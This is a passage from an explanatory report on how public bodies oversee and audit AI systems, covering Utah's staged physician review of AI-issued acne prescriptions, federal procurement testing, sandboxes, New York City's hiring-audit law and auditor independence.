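The instruction has to name something that could prove the answer wrong, unlike the sources that misled some physicians in the dermatology study. A model that has misunderstood a claim may propose a check based on the same misunderstanding, so experienced caseworkers should probably write the checks for common types of claim. Check instructions are the least tested of these ideas, but they have the most to offer an office with ordinary caseworkers and no analysts.

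### Loosening review in stages

However an office uses stated uncertainty, it has to decide how closely to watch a new system and when to watch it less. Utah's second prescribing experiment, which began on October 5, 2026, sets this out in advance. An AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

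- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward, every day.
- From then on, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

Approving prescriptions in advance prevents errors, while daily review lets a physician correct them after the patient has the prescription. Reviewing a weekly sample mostly measures how often errors happen, and does so slowly. If the sample were 20 prescriptions and the error rate rose to 5%, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the first week. It would take about a month for a clean record to become very unlikely.

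By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%, provided that physicians notice the errors. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. That could mean the system is accurate, or that busy clinicians approve most of what they see. Including some deliberately wrong prescriptions in the first 100 would help distinguish between these explanations. Patients would be safe as long as someone kept a list of the planted prescriptions, so that any the physician missed would be stopped at the approval step.

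Utah has limited the harm that an undetected error could do. The system offers only topical treatments, does not handle severe acne, and chooses from pre-approved treatment plans. These limits make a fairly short trial easier to defend, though the same 500 patients would be weak evidence for a system that prescribed heart drugs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires Nolla to have the expertise to monitor its own system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement is explicitly not an endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

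Nolla also has a commercial reason to loosen review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that its service starts at $4.99 a month. At that price, a company could not pay a physician to approve every prescription for long. This doesn't make the later stages unsafe, but it means someone other than the company should decide whether the results justify them.

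The older Doctronic pilot shows why. It follows a similar plan, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. When the state's medical licensing board challenged that pilot, the AI office declined to suspend it, partly because licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase, according to Hooper Lundy. That was a good reason at the time, but it gets weaker as physician oversight decreases, and by then the state needs convincing results from the early phase to justify continuing.

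Utah is now considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill of November 24. Under the draft, a review would be meaningful only if a licensed clinician assessed each output, with that patient in mind, before the patient received it. Nolla's first stage appears to meet this definition. Its later stages do not, so the draft would treat a system used that way as autonomous. That description is more accurate than calling the review of a weekly sample human oversight.

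### Borrowing expertise

A small council can't run a trial like Utah's, but it may be able to use tests that a better-equipped body has designed or carried out, just as hospitals rely on medicines that others have tested.

For US federal agencies, the main rule is M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to bring together staff with technical, legal and purchasing knowledge, and to write terms on data and ownership into their contracts. It also provides for testing with data that the vendor cannot see. But GAO's summary of the memorandum uses "should" for the teams and the contract terms, while agencies "are encouraged" to test a product before awarding the contract, so an agency in a hurry can skip the most informative step.

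Hidden test data matter because a vendor can, even without bad intent, build its product around cases it has seen. Suppose an agency tests a model on 500 old claims, 200 of which were in the vendor's training data. The model gets all 200 right, and 240 of the other 300. It scores 88%, but the agency should expect 80% on new claims, an error rate two thirds higher than in the test. Withholding a few hundred decided claims from every vendor takes little effort, and an office can do it without a data scientist, provided its caseworkers decided those claims correctly.

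USAi, a platform that the General Services Administration opened to federal agencies in August 2025, lets officials try language models from several companies. An agency can put 50 of its own questions to each model and compare the answers before choosing one. This works well for a chatbot or drafting tool, but it is less useful for a finished fraud-scoring product, which combines a model with a vendor's data and software. Someone at the agency also still has to know which answers are right.

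A *sandbox* goes further by letting a company or public body try a system under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Utah's pilots are sandboxes. In Chile, an AI bill that the government sent to Congress in 2024 would let public bodies set up controlled testing spaces. A ministry with specialists could use one to test a product that hundreds of municipalities might later buy. The municipalities would then need to know how closely their own cases resembled those in the test, which they could not learn from a pass or fail result alone.

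IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard published in 2025 by the international engineering association IEEE, describes a procedure for buyers but includes no test results. The steps are defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their products, writing the contract and monitoring the system afterward. A purchasing officer who follows them is less likely to forget to ask for an error rate, but may still be unable to judge the answer. This is also the main weakness of the procurement checklists described earlier.

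### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires outside audits of software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 out of 100 women and 40 out of 100 men, the *impact ratio* for women is 30/40, or 0.75. This is useful to know, but *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the test is narrow. Software that picked applicants at random would do very well, with ratios close to 1. An employer that took a good audit as proof that its software finds good workers would be overtrusting the software, because the audit doesn't measure that.

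Companies also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers software that "substantially assists" a decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that under the city's definition, the software's output has to be the only factor, the most important one, or a reason for overruling other conclusions. *Null Compliance* looked at 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest broke the law and how many had concluded that it didn't cover them.

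DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the state comptroller's December 2025 report on how well the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all of those were real, the department's detection rate was at most about 6%, worse than that of the weak reviewers in the flagging example.

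The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have advised it. It relied mostly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Requiring audits by law had moved the shortage of expertise from employers to the regulator. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including more training and demonstrations of the software.

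Outside testers also have to know which systems exist. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later audit, which found that the city still lacked a full inventory of its AI tools because it relied on agencies to report them. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Both can be true, because a growing list can still omit tools that agencies don't recognize as AI.

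### Who pays the assessor

Under New York's law, the employer chooses and hires the auditor who judges its software, and it might not rehire an auditor who finds serious problems. The federal government has the same difficulty with cloud computing services. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the government verifies the security of these services through "independent" assessors who are paid by the companies they assess. Dudley presents this as a warning for AI, where agencies with few experts of their own will be tempted to rely on similar arrangements.

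Utah's pilots have a version of this problem. Doctronic's own physicians produced the first results on its system, and Nolla's chief medical advisor is on the team of physicians overseeing its pilot. These physicians may be conscientious, and they know the systems well, but their employers need good results before they can do without most of the physicians' reviews. Utah seems to have recognized the problem. Its AI office has started an independent review of Doctronic, and the agreement with Nolla provides for auditors whom the state has vetted. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators with its newest pilots.

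*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that suggests how much the way auditors are paid affects their reports. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other staff repeated some of the measurements as a check. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants began to pollute less.

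The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An AI system's error rate is also harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. The repeated measurements may be the easiest part to copy. A state could have a second team retest one in ten of the AI products that paid assessors approve, and publish how often the two disagree. New York's comptroller did much the same with 32 hiring audits, and needed only documents that employers had already put on their websites.
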